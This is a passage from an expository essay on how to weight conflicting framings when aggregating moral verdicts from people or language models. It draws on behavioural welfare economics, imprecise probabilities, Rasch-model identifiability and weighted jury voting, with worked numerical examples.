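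## Can a verdict be reached without choosing weights?

With equal weighting, frequency weighting and expert sets, someone still has to choose the weights, or at least decide what to count. Economists have a similar problem when people's choices change with the presentation. For example, far more employees join a pension plan that enrols them automatically than one they have to sign up for. Some economists have tried to find out what people want without averaging over presentations, either by accepting only conclusions that hold under every presentation or by counting only the people whose choices don't change. A researcher can also compute the average under many weightings and report a verdict only if every average gives the same one.

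### Agreement under every framing

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank option x above option y for a person only if, under any framing, that person never picks y when x is available. Framings include the options' labels, their presentation and the time of the choice. If a student would pick the sure programme after reading "saved" and the gamble after reading "die", the rule doesn't rank the two programmes and treats either as acceptable.

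Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never form a loop, with x above y, y above z and z above x. They also prove that any rule that ranks more pairs of options will sometimes overrule a choice the person made.

The rule needs no weights, and near-duplicates don't affect it. A tenth "kill one" wording that draws the same answers as the other nine would shift an equally weighted average but not the rule's verdict. However, adding a framing can only remove rankings, never create them, so one odd wording can block a conclusion that all the others support.

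The drawback is that the rule may give no verdict. Bernheim and Rangel accept that it can rank very few options when choices conflict severely, and *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) also notes that such a strong requirement can leave the ranking incomplete. This may not matter much for ordinary choices. In *Predictive Power In Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2021) tested the approach on standard laboratory and field data and found that it usually left little ambiguity.

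Moral framings can produce more conflict. When Huang and colleagues had models choose between lettered options, the verdict was the same under every wording for only about half of the story scores. A rule requiring complete agreement would give no verdict on the rest.

Language models also give occasional stray replies. Suppose a model condemns an act with probability 0.99 under each of six framings, and a researcher collects ten replies per framing. The chance that all 60 replies condemn the act is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. With 100 replies per framing, it falls to about 0.2%. Applied literally, the rule would make a verdict less likely as the researcher collected more replies. A looser version requires only a majority under each framing, which is the range condition used as a rule.

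Bernheim and Rangel let a researcher restore some rankings by setting aside choices made under unsuitable framings. The clearest reason to set a choice aside is that the person misunderstood the options. In their example, a person chooses x after hearing both options described aloud, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the choice of x is the better guide.

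They are more sceptical of following whichever choice a person makes most often. Frequency can be defined in competing ways, and counting the variations on a framing is unreliable because anyone can create more of them. A rare framing may also be the one that best helps people decide. Asking people which of their own answers should stand doesn't settle the matter either, because that choice is also made under some framing, and the researcher would have to justify giving it priority.

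Excluding a framing gives it a weight of zero. The unanimity rule therefore still requires someone to decide which framings to include, though not how much each one should count.

### Counting only consistent judges

To check whether a person agrees with themselves across framings, a researcher needs their answer to each one, and most experiments show each participant only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to estimate what consistent judges favour from the group percentages alone. Their method makes four assumptions:

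- What a person really favours doesn't depend on the framing. This is invariance again.
- The framing a person gets is unrelated to how they would answer. Random assignment ensures this.
- Anyone who would give the same answer under both framings really favours that answer.
- The framing pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. Goldin and Reck call this *frame monotonicity*.

Let Y(1) be the share of people who favour an option under the framing that draws more support for it, and Y(0) the share under the other framing. If the framing pushes everyone it affects the same way, then each person either always says yes, always says no, or says yes only under the more favourable framing.

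Under the less favourable framing, the only people who say yes are those who always do, so they make up Y(0) of the group. Under the more favourable framing, the only people who say no are those who always do, so they make up 1 − Y(1). Support among consistent judges is therefore

y = Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1))

The denominator is C, the share of people who are consistent.

Goldin and Reck illustrate this with an invented internet company that wants to use its customers' data. If customers have to opt in, 40% give permission, and if they have to opt out, 65% do. So 40% would give permission either way, 35% would refuse either way, and 25% go along with the default. Of the 75% who choose consistently, 53% (0.40 / 0.75) favour giving permission. The table applies the same formula to the disease problem, to the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's later study, and to a real pension plan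 that Goldin and Reck analysed.

| Option | Support under the two framings | Consistent judges | Support among consistent judges | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the company use the data | 40%, 65% | 75% | 53% | 52.5% |
| Sure programme, students | 22%, 72% | 50% | 44% | 47% |
| Sure programme, philosophers | 21%, 68% | 53% | 40% | 44.5% |
| Join the pension plan | 49.1%, 85.9% | 63.2% | 77.7% | 67.5% |

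The estimates are less precise than the averages because they describe only part of the group. The standard-error formula in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) gives a 95% interval of about 34% to 54% for the students' 44%, twice as wide as the interval for their equal-weight average.

### Why equal weights pull the average towards one half

In every row of the table, the equal-weight average is closer to 50% than support among consistent judges is. Under the less favourable framing, only consistent supporters say yes, and they make up Cy of the group. Under the more favourable one, all the switchers join them, which brings support to Cy + (1 − C). If the more favourable framing has weight w, the averaged verdict is

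V_w = Cy + (1 − C)w

When w is one half, this equals Cy + (1 − C)/2. The switchers, who make up 1 − C of the group, count as evenly divided whatever the consistent judges think.

Goldin and Reck point out that this could decide a referendum that needs more than a simple majority. Suppose a proposal needs two thirds of the vote, 60% of voters are consistent, and 70% of those support it. If half the ballot papers use each wording, expected support is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 / 2 = 62%, so the proposal fails. With the same 70% support among consistent voters, it would pass only if at least 83% of voters were consistent.

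The pull towards one half can also reverse the ranking of two acts. If only 30% of judges are consistent about act A and 80% of those approve of it, the equal-weight average is 59%. If 80% of judges are consistent about act B and 65% of those approve of it, the average is 62%. B then ranks higher, although A has more support among consistent judges.

With two equally weighted framings, people who switch answers between them don't affect which side wins, because each contributes one yes and one no. The average is therefore above one half exactly when more people always say yes than always say no, even if the framing pushes some people in the opposite direction from the rest. This agreement with the majority of consistent judges is a better argument for equal weighting than ignorance about which framing to prefer.

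The argument doesn't extend to longer lists, because a switcher may say yes to one wording and no to four. In the earlier example, four "kill one" wordings had 40% approval and one "save five" wording had 70%. If the same people answer all four "kill one" wordings alike, 40% always approve and 30% never do, so support among consistent judges is 0.40 / 0.70, or 57%. The equal-weight average is 46%, so the two methods give opposite verdicts.

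For lists like this, Goldin and Reck use only the two framings that push hardest in each direction. Their method assumes that anyone who says yes under one framing would also say yes under any framing that pushes harder towards yes. Near-duplicates then have no effect, however many there are, but extreme wordings have a large effect, so the verdict still depends on who draws up the list. For example, if the researcher added a wording with "butcher" that drew 20% approval, support among consistent judges would fall from 57% to 40% (0.20 / 0.50).

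### What the group as a whole favours

Goldin and Reck's formula describes only the consistent judges. To find the whole group's support, a researcher also needs to know u, the share of switchers who really favour the option. Total support is Cy + (1 − C)u. This has the same form as V_w, with u in place of w, so the averaged verdict equals the group's real support only if the weight on the more favourable framing equals u. Equal weighting is correct if half the switchers really favour the option.

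The percentages contain no information about u, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The group's real support could therefore be anywhere between Y(0) and Y(1), which for the sure programme means between 22% and 72%. A researcher could obtain the same range by varying the weights.

All of this assumes that a framing never pushes people in opposite directions. If it can, the bounds are much wider:

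max(Y(0) + Y(1) − 1, 0) ≤ real support ≤ min(Y(0) + Y(1), 1)

For the disease problem, the bounds are 0% and 94%. Goldin and Reck conclude from these bounds that most people may favour an option that most people reject under every framing. An invented group of 100 people shows how this can happen.

| People | Answer under wording A | Answer under wording B | What they really favour |
|---|---|---|---|
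| 30 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 40 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | No | No | No |

Although 70% of the group really favour the act, each wording puts some of them off, so it gets only 30% support under wording A and 40% under wording B. Every weighting of the two wordings gives an average between 30% and 40%, so none can give the right majority. Counting only the judges who give the same verdict under both wordings would also give the wrong majority, because they all oppose the act.

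The example is extreme, because everyone who switches favours the act and the wordings mislead them in only one direction. But a researcher can't rule it out from the two percentages alone. Even when the range condition holds, the researcher can conclude that most of the group really favours the verdict only by assuming that people who answer consistently mean what they say and that the framing pushes everyone the same way.

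The assumption about direction is hard to confirm when each person sees only one framing. Goldin and Reck could check it only for groups of employees, divided by income, age, sex and race. Automatic enrolment raised participation in every group, as the assumption predicts, but some individuals could still have gone the other way. The evidence for language models is less favourable. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, changing the prompt mostly moved verdicts towards clearing the narrator, but nearly a fifth of the switches went the other way. Some of those may have been random variation, but a researcher shouldn't assume that all of them were.

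### Are consistent judges a good guide?

If people whose verdicts change with the wording or order have no real view of the case, an estimate that leaves them out misses nothing. Goldin and Reck mention this position and attribute it to Fischhoff. If these people do have views, their views may differ from those of people who judge consistently.

The pension data suggest that consistent employees, who would make the same choice under either default, were more likely to want to join than inconsistent ones. When the employer changed from voluntary sign-up to automatic enrolment in 1998, participation among new employees rose from 49.1% to 85.9%. In groups where more employees were consistent, a larger share of the consistent employees wanted to join. Goldin and Reck then assumed that consistent and inconsistent employees with the same income, age, sex and race had the same preferences, and estimated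 that 70.9% of inconsistent employees wanted to join, compared with 77.7% of consistent ones. Under a different model, in which people stay with the default unless opting out is worth the trouble, the estimate for inconsistent employees was 56.1%. The estimates for the whole workforce were 75.0% and 69.2%, so a majority wanted to join under both models.

In a moral case, the difference could easily change the majority. People who think killing is always wrong will probably say so under any wording, while people who weigh each case may be easier to sway. Suppose 30% of a group always reject a sacrifice, 20% always accept it, and 50% change their answer with the wording. Among the consistent judges, 40% accept the sacrifice. But if 70% of the switchers would favour it after careful thought, the group favours it by 55% to 45%.

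Goldin and Reck suggest learning about switchers by changing how easily the framing sways people without changing what they favour, for example by giving some people a ten-digit number to memorise. They extend the invented privacy example with two conditions. In one, the two defaults produce the original 40% and 65%. In the other, where the default has less influence, they produce 45% and 50%. The share of consistent customers rises from 75% to 95%, and support among them falls from 53% to 47%, which reverses the majority. This happens because only a quarter of the newly consistent customers, who are 20% of the total, favour giving permission.

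Applying this to moral judgments requires something that reliably weakens the framing effect. The obvious candidates are giving people more time and encouraging them to reflect, but neither made a detectable difference to the effect among the philosophers or other academics in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study.

Consistent judges can also be wrong. Goldin and Reck describe people who choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Some take the smaller payment whichever option is the default, because they give too much weight to the present. Their consistency shows only that the default didn't sway them. Similarly, if the victims are foreigners in every wording of a moral case, a prejudiced judge may give the same answer each time.

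The method also assumes that everyone strictly favours one option. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out that the percentages in the disease problem do not measure how much the students would lose by choosing differently. A student who cared only about the expected number of survivors would lose nothing, because both programmes save 200 people on average. That student has no preference for the formula to recover, and may choose according to the wording or pick the same programme under both wordings out of habit.

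A researcher can give the same language model every framing and observe directly whether its verdict changes. But 30 replies from one model can't be treated as 30 judges with settled views. If 40% of a model's replies are yes under one framing and 65% are yes under another, the researcher can't infer that 40% would have been yes under both. Goldin and Reck's formula makes more sense if each judge is a different model, but models from the same developer may share the same errors.

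### Reporting an interval

In the remaining approach, the researcher still averages verdicts but no longer tries to find a single correct weighting. Instead, the researcher chooses a set W of acceptable weightings, calculates V_w for each, and reports the lowest and highest values. The act gets a verdict only if both values are above one half or both are below it.

If W contains a single weighting, the result is an ordinary averaged verdict. If it contains every possible weighting, the interval runs from the lowest per-framing verdict to the highest, and there is a verdict only if the range condition holds. Between these extremes, the verdict can depend on which weights are allowed. In the disease problem, letting the weight on "saved" vary from 40% to 60% puts support for the sure programme between 42% and 52%, so there is no verdict because the interval includes 50%. Letting it vary from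 30% to 50% puts support between 37% and 47%, so the gamble wins. Neither interval includes sampling error, which would widen the first to about 37% to 57%.

With more framings, the researcher can set a minimum and a maximum for each weight. The average is highest when every framing gets its minimum and the remaining weight goes to the framings with the most support, filling each to its maximum before moving to the next. It is lowest when the remaining weight goes to the framings with the least support first. The table shows the results for the four robbery proposals.

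| Permitted weight on each proposal | Small open-source models | Chinese models | US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 52% to 100% | 20% to 50% | 0% to 98% |
| 15% to 35% | 83% to 93% | 29% to 39% | 35% to 56% |
| 20% to 30% | 85% to 90% | 32% to 36% | 40% to 51% |

The verdict from the small open-source models is in favor of the robbery under all three sets of weights. The verdict from the Chinese models is clearly against it once the weights have moderate limits. The US models yield no verdict even when every weight must be within five percentage points of equal, although their equal-weight average of 45.5% looks like a majority against the robbery.

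Philosophers and statisticians use a similar method for uncertain beliefs. *Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) describes representing a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, like a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. A set can show differences in evidence that a single number can't. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses can give heads a probability of 0.5, while someone who knows nothing about the coin can use the whole range from 0 to 1.

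An interval of verdicts also distinguishes the imaginary coin-tosser from the model that always picks the first option, even though both have the same equal-weight average. If the weights on the two orders can vary freely, the coin-tosser's interval is the single point 0.5, while the other model's runs from 0 to 1.

The *Encyclopedia* also discusses an argument by Chandler, inspired by Bertrand's paradox. A person who spreads belief evenly over a quantity doesn't spread it evenly over the quantity's inverse, even though both describe the same thing. A set containing every probability function avoids this problem. Similarly, the set of all weightings is the same whether a researcher lists wordings one by one or sorts them into types first, but equal weighting can give a wording a different weight in each case.

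But complete openness can lead to what the *Encyclopedia* calls belief inertia. Someone who starts by allowing every probability from 0 to 1 for a hypothesis can still be left with that full range after seeing the evidence. A researcher who allows every estimate of how often people use each wording could therefore study users' questions for years without narrowing the set of weights. Excluding the most extreme possibilities at the start avoids this, but someone has to decide what is too extreme.

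### When someone has to act

A researcher can report that there is no verdict, but a hospital or chatbot may still have to act. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for choosing when a set of probabilities doesn't settle which option is best. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes one of them, *maximality*, under which you prefer A to B only if A has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set, and you may choose any option if you prefer no other option to it. If weightings replace distributions, maximality permits either programme in the disease problem whenever the interval includes one half.

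A stricter rule, *E-admissibility*, permits only options that come first under at least one weighting in the set. It can rule out compromises that maximality permits. In the case of the nurse with the careless colleague, readers who see the summary about patients might give reporting 80% approval, silence 20% and a private talk 45%. Readers who see the summary about the colleague's career might give 20%, 80% and 45%. Under any weighting, either reporting or silence has at least 50% approval, so a private talk never comes first and E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality permits it because neither of the other options beats it under every weighting.

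Another rule, *Γ-maximin*, chooses the option with the best worst case, so it gives an answer in the disease problem unless there is a tie. If the weight on "saved" can be anything from 40% to 60%, support is at least 42% for the sure programme and at least 48% for the gamble, so the gamble wins. When support for two options sums to 100%, this is the same as checking whether the midpoint of one option's range of support is above or below 50%. The rule is therefore equivalent to using a single weighting, the middle of the permitted range, which is determined by whoever sets the limits. For the two experts who wanted weights of 50% and 70% on "saved", it gives the same verdict as their bargain at 60%.

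Treating cases separately can also produce a set of answers that no acceptable weighting supports. The *Encyclopedia* describes a version of a problem by Elga about two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Someone who knows nothing about the coin may be allowed to refuse each bet, but accepting both guarantees a gain of 5.

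Something equivalent can happen with moral verdicts. Suppose one act gets 70% support under wording A and 40% under wording B, and a second act gets 40% and 70%. Each act's interval runs from 40% to 70%, which includes 50%, so neither has a verdict. But if the same weights apply to both acts, their average support is 55%, whatever the weights are. A chatbot that rejected both acts out of caution would therefore go against the majority of judgments overall. A researcher with several related cases should compute intervals for the combined answers too.

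### Who decides which weightings are acceptable?

Choosing W raises a weaker form of the original problem. In the disease problem, where the critical weight on "saved" is 56%, the gamble wins if a researcher allows weights from 30% to 55%, but there is no verdict if the upper limit is 57%. A researcher can therefore narrow the set to get a verdict or widen it to avoid an unwelcome one.

Still, a disagreement about sets is less serious than a disagreement about single weightings. Two researchers who each use a single weighting can reach opposite verdicts from the same answers, but this can't happen if they use sets that have at least one weighting in common. The average under that weighting lies in both of their intervals, so one interval can't be entirely above one half while the other is entirely below it. One researcher may still have a verdict where the other has none.

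The economist Edward Leamer argued in *Sensitivity Analyses Would Help* (1985) that a conclusion is sturdy only if the set of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting interval is narrow enough to be useful. If only an implausibly narrow set produces a useful interval, the conclusion is too fragile to believe. By this standard, the Chinese models' opposition to the robbery is fairly sturdy, but the US models' opposition is fragile because it disappears when the weights move by five points.

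Leamer's standard leaves open who judges credibility. A researcher could include every weighting that some member of a panel defends. Levi, whom the *Encyclopedia* cites, argued that sets of probabilities represent disagreement within a group better than a single compromise does. But then any panellist can prevent a verdict, so whoever appoints the panel has a large influence on the result. Symmetry can set the weights on the two orders of a pair of answer options at 50% each, but it leaves the weights on paraphrases mostly open. Even a wide set of weightings covers only the wordings that were tested.

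A researcher can leave the choice of weights to readers by publishing the verdict under each framing and the weights at which the majority changes. For the disease problem, readers can use the critical weight alone to check whether all the weights they find acceptable give the same verdict.

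## Is any weighting principled?

If the framings conflict, a researcher can't learn which weights are right from judgments of the cases, however many they collect.

### What more judgments cannot settle

Suppose people judge many dilemmas under several framings. Let L_df be the log-odds of a favourable verdict on dilemma d under framing f. The simplest model adds two terms:

L_df = θ_d + φ_f

Here θ_d is the support for the act in dilemma d, and φ_f is the effect of framing f. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) uses a similar model for LLMs' answers to test questions, with parameters for the prompt format and for the question.

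Now add a constant c to every θ_d and subtract it from every φ_f. All the sums stay the same, so the new terms fit the data exactly as well as the old ones. To get a single answer, the researcher has to add a rule, and a natural one is that the weighted framing terms sum to zero:

Σ_f w_f φ_f = 0

Multiplying the model by w_f and summing over the framings then gives θ_d = Σ_f w_f L_df, so the dilemma term is an average of the log-odds with weights taken from the rule. In the disease problem, 72% chose the sure programme under "saved" and 22% under "die". The model can split these results into a dilemma term and framing effects in many ways.

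| Weight on "saved" | Dilemma term | The same as a percentage | "Saved" term | "Die" term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.27 | 22% | 2.21 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.16 | 46% | 1.11 | −1.11 |
| 70% | 0.28 | 57% | 0.66 | −1.55 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 72% | 0 | −2.21 |

Every row reproduces the 72% and the 22%. More participants would make those two figures more precise but wouldn't help choose between the rows. More dilemmas wouldn't help either, because the same constant can shift all the dilemma terms.

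Researchers who study exams have long known about this problem. In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer are the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. *identifiability of non linear logistic test models* (2000) points out that adding a constant to both changes nothing, so even very large samples can't determine the level. Fixing a weighted sum of the difficulties sets the level, but any weights will do as long as they don't add up to zero. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) makes the difficulties sum to zero, which amounts to equal weights. This choice does little harm when comparing students who took the same exam, but a moral verdict depends on the level itself, because the question is whether support is above one half.

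Exam researchers can also fix the level with an *anchor*. When they compare two groups of students, a gap in the results could mean that the groups differ in ability or that the questions are harder for one group. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) explains that a question known to be equally hard for both groups rules out an arbitrary shift. The equivalent here would be a framing known to be neutral. Its term would be zero, so the verdict under that framing would be the answer.

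Without a known anchor, a researcher can assume something about how the effects are distributed, such as that most questions are unaffected. This works badly for wordings. In the earlier invented example, four "kill one" wordings draw 40% approval and one "save five" wording draws 70%. If most wordings are neutral, the true level must be 40%. With one "kill one" wording and four "save five" wordings, the same assumption gives 70%, so the result again depends on the number of near-duplicates on each side.

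### Which comparisons survive

Comparisons between dilemmas are on firmer ground. Subtracting one dilemma's log-odds from another's under the same framing removes the framing term:

L_1f − L_2f = θ_1 − θ_2

The constant c cancels too. If the additive model holds, the gap is the same under every framing, so no choice of weights can change the ranking.

The model fails when a framing affects some dilemmas more than others, which statisticians call an *interaction*. In *Nonorthogonal Analysis of Variance*, Cramer and Appelbaum (1980) give an example without an interaction, in which one treatment scores 10 and 20 under two conditions and another scores 30 and 40. The second treatment leads by 20 whatever the weights. In their example with an interaction, the first treatment scores 10 and 20 and the second scores 20 and 10. The second leads by 10 if all the weight is on the first condition, ties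 if the weight is split evenly, and trails by 10 if all the weight is on the second condition. Cramer and Appelbaum reserve the term "main effect" for a difference that is the same in every condition. No such difference exists when there is an interaction, so the difference between the treatments' averages depends on the weights.

An interaction doesn't always reverse a ranking. In a study by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello that Demaree-Cotton tabulates, people judged two trolley cases in different orders. Turning the trolley was acceptable to 94% of those who read that case first and 78% of those who read it second. Pushing a man off a footbridge was acceptable to 48% when it came first and 46% when it came second, which was not a significant difference. Turning the trolley therefore leads by 48 points when it comes first and 30 when it comes second, so the weights change the size of the lead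 but can't eliminate it. For the US models in Elkins and Chun's experiment, by contrast, the ranking of robbing the store and firing on the building did depend on the weights.

Judgments can at least show whether there is an interaction. If there is, a researcher also has to choose how to separate it from the overall level, and that choice can greatly affect the results. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 test questions. It estimated how much better or worse each model did when the correct answer was, say, "Yes" or "A". For each model, Luo and colleagues made these effects sum to zero over 41 categories of answer, counting every category equally. But the categories contain different numbers of questions, so the effects don't average zero over the questions. When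 they removed that average from the scores, two models whose totals differed by only 14 correct answers moved hundreds of places in opposite directions. If they had weighted each category by its number of questions, the average would have counted as part of each model's overall ability. With the same fit, removing the answer effects would then have changed no model's rank.

### Framings with a good record

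If the weights can't be based on the judgments themselves, they must be based on something else. One candidate is how often each framing has led to the right answer in cases where that answer is already agreed.

Suppose framing f gives the right verdict with probability r_f, whichever answer is right. A "yes" under that framing then multiplies the odds that "yes" is right by r_f / (1 − r_f), and a "no" divides them by the same amount. If the two answers start out equally likely and the framings err independently, the effects multiply, so their logarithms add. The best rule is a weighted vote in which each framing has the weight

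ln(r_f / (1 − r_f))

Nitzan and Paroush (1982) proved this for groups of people in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. Shapley and Grofman (1984) illustrate it in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* with five voters, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three of whom are right 60% of the time.

| Rule | Chance that the group is right |
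|---|---|
| One of the best voters decides | 90.0% |
| Simple majority | 87.7% |
| Log-odds weights | 92.7% |

The log-odds weights are about 39% for each of the two better voters and 7% for each of the other three. With these weights, the better two decide the outcome when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. Any weights with that effect do equally well, including 26% for each of the better voters and 16% for each of the others. So even when the voters' records are known, they don't determine a unique weighting for a given group.

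The method can also be applied to averaged verdicts. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* extends the result from votes to inputs such as degrees of belief. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each language model's answer probabilities by that model's log-odds weight. With two possible answers and positive weights, this gives the same verdict as scaling the weights to sum to one and comparing V_w with one half. If "saved" wordings give the right answer in 95% of agreed cases and "die" wordings in 80%, "saved" gets 68% of the weight and support for the sure programme is 56%. If the two accuracy rates were swapped, support would be 38%.

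If people agree on a case under every wording, all the wordings get it right, so the case gives no reason to weight one above another. Demaree-Cotton notes that framing effects outside ethics shrink or disappear when people hold strong attitudes, and people probably hold strong attitudes about agreed moral cases. A wording's record on these cases may usefully show whether readers understand it, but it is little evidence of whether the wording misleads them in a close case.

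Giving each framing a single weight also assumes that it errs equally often in both directions, but framing effects usually push one way. Suppose a wording gets a "yes" for 95% of acceptable acts and 40% of unacceptable ones. A "yes" then multiplies the odds that the act is acceptable by 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, while a "no" divides them by 0.60 / 0.05, or 12. The best rule is still a weighted vote, but the threshold for a "yes" verdict need not be half the total weight.

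The assumption that wordings err independently is a bigger problem. In *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1984), Nitzan and Paroush call independence "clearly very restrictive" and show that voters who only follow others should get no weight. Suppose the "kill one" wordings are each right 70% of the time and the "save five" wording 80%, which gives them weights of 0.85 and 1.39. If the four "kill one" wordings err independently, their combined weight is 3.39 and the verdict is against the act. If they are near-duplicates that always err together, they count once and the verdict is in favour. Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting dependent voters into blocs and weighting each bloc by its own record, but someone has to decide which voters belong in the same bloc.

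One model's answers under several framings are far from independent. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) point out in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that even different models share training data, designs and prompts. In their three-judge example, a rule that assumes independence assigns near certainty to the wrong answer, even though it uses the correct accuracy for each judge. They also prove that adding judges need not help, even if every judge is better than chance.

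### When no answers are agreed

Rozza and colleagues estimate each model's reliability without an answer key. Their method alternates between guessing the right answers from the models' current weights and updating the weights from those guesses. They tested nine small language models on 1,560 questions in subjects such as science and mathematics. The combined answers were right 76.9% of the time, 2 percentage points higher than the best single model. Accuracy was about the same when the researchers used an answer key to set the weights.

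The method assumes that each question has one true answer and that the models err independently. Near-duplicate wordings would agree with one another and so look reliable. Yes/no verdicts also bring back the identification problem, because swapping "right" and "wrong" for every case and replacing each reliability r with 1 − r leaves the predicted pattern of agreement unchanged. A researcher can rule out the reversed version by assuming that most framings are better than chance, but that assumption doesn't come from the answers. Rozza and colleagues could check their results against an answer key afterwards, which nobody can do for a disputed dilemma.

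Shapley and Grofman suggest another way to define competence when there may be no correct choice, which is to treat the majority verdict of an infinitely large population as correct and score each voter by how well they match it. This definition is workable for voters but circular for framings, because the population would have to read the case in some wording before it could vote.

### Framings people stand by

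Another standard gives more weight to the framings whose verdicts people endorse after seeing the alternatives. This resembles what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit together.

In the disease problem, endorsement could supply the number that Goldin and Reck's method leaves unknown, the share of switchers who really favour the sure programme. If the wording pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, half the students are switchers, and the correct weight on "saved" equals the share of them who really favour the sure programme. If 60% of the switchers stand by it after seeing both texts, the weight is 60% and the sure programme wins with 52% of all students.

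This gives the weight a clear meaning, but the weight then applies only to one dilemma and one group. A researcher who has asked everyone for a considered verdict can also simply count those verdicts, without needing the weight on "saved".

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed a more general scheme, discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He would give each of a person's preferences a weight, even where they conflict, and add them up into a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. *Meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences, raise or lower these weights. For example, someone who wants to be free of bias would give less weight to a preference they regard as a bias.

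A person who doesn't want loaded language to sway them could apply this to moral wordings, but that wish doesn't identify which wording is loaded. Someone might think that "saved" hides the deaths, or that "die" hides the rescues. Armstrong accepts that the scheme needs assumptions, because behaviour alone can't establish what a person prefers. Because asking about preferences can also create them, Armstrong relies on short hypothetical questions that disturb the person's thinking as little as possible, and gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, which include many moral dilemmas.

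The reflection may also depend on framing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether people who do the same thing should get different punishments if their acts turn out differently by chance. According to Demaree-Cotton's table of the results, 29% agreed after first judging cases of good luck and 45% after first judging cases of bad luck. People might use a general principle like this to correct their judgments of cases, and the order of the cases affected whether philosophers accepted it. But among the philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics, 38% agreed in either order, and the other groups showed no effect.

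If the wording of the reflective question matters, a researcher would need weights for its wordings too. This regress may be harmless if each step affects fewer people. In the disease problem, 50% of the students change their answers with the wording. Suppose rewording the reflective question changes the answers of a fifth of those students, or 10% of the total, and a further round of reflection leaves a fifth of that 10% unsettled. Only 2% of all the students are then still in doubt, so the weights matter only when the verdict is very close. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that telling people to consider other descriptions made no detectable difference to framing effects. If reflection doesn't reduce the share who switch, further rounds won't settle the verdict.

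### Weights by agreement

The standards so far try to make the average more accurate, or closer to what people really think. A procedural approach instead justifies weights by how people agreed on them. It may appeal to readers of *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which rejects the idea that human preferences are normatively basic. On that view, reflecting what people favour isn't enough to justify an average, so anyone asked to follow it could want a further reason, which a fair agreement on the weights might provide.

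Such an agreement needs participants, equal access to the relevant facts, and a rule for combining proposals. The choice of rule can change the verdict. Suppose five panel members propose weights of 40%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 90% for the "saved" wording. Using the median, 55%, gives the sure programme 49.5% support, so it loses. Using the mean, 59%, gives it 51.5%, so it wins.

One argument for the median is that a panel member can't pull it up by exaggerating, as the member who proposed 90% does with the mean. Changing that proposal to 61% would leave the median the same. But this argument is about fair voting and would apply equally to a panel choosing a budget. It isn't evidence that people's judgments are most accurate at a weight of 55%.

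The agreement can still bind those who made it. If a hospital and its patients' representatives agree on weights for a survey before anyone sees the answers, they have good reason to abide by the result. Someone who took no part, or who thinks the survey asked the wrong question, doesn't have the same reason. The panel could also skip the weights and vote on the programme itself. Choosing weights first helps only if the panel wants a rule for many future cases or wants to learn from outsiders' judgments.

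### Does the purpose decide?

Cramer and Appelbaum say that weights "may be freely chosen, depending on the substantive problem". They see the equally weighted average as one of many, and often not the most interesting one. This is convincing when the purpose is specific. For example, to forecast a chatbot's answers, a company needs weights that match the distribution of its users' questions.

A purpose such as "find out whether people think the act is wrong" doesn't determine the weights, because two researchers can share it and still disagree about how much "saved" and "die" should count. A purpose can also lead people to change the wrong part of the calculation. Someone who believes that wrongly approving a killing is worse than wrongly forbidding one may be tempted to give "kill" wordings more weight. In Shapley and Grofman's model, a prior reason to be wary of one option raises the majority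 it needs but doesn't change the voters' weights. A cautious hospital could therefore require 60% support for a sacrifice without treating one wording as more informative than another.

Others hold that some framings are better than others. This is plausible when a text omits a relevant fact or readers misunderstand it, and researchers can check for both without looking at the moral verdicts. For example, they could ask participants how many people will live and die under each programme. If participants answer equally accurately whether they read the "saved" or the "die" wording, the check doesn't resolve the conflict between their verdicts.

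Sometimes wordings that seem to differ in quality are different questions. Demaree-Cotton's table includes a study by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich of a case in which someone can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. The table shows how many people thought the shooting was morally obligatory.

| Group | The agent is "you" | The agent is "Jim" |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| Others | 19% | 53% |

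The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong considers the agent's identity morally irrelevant, which would make the "you" and "Jim" versions two framings of one case. Demaree-Cotton doubts this, because readers know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about Jim's. If that is right, each reader of the "you" version judges a different person, and no weighting of the two versions' results would produce a verdict on a single case.

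A clearly better framing need not get all the weight. In Shapley and Grofman's group, adding three voters who were right 60% of the time gave better results than relying on a voter who was right 90% of the time. This gain depends on the weaker voters making independent mistakes. If a worse wording always misleads people in the same direction, including it may only make the average worse.
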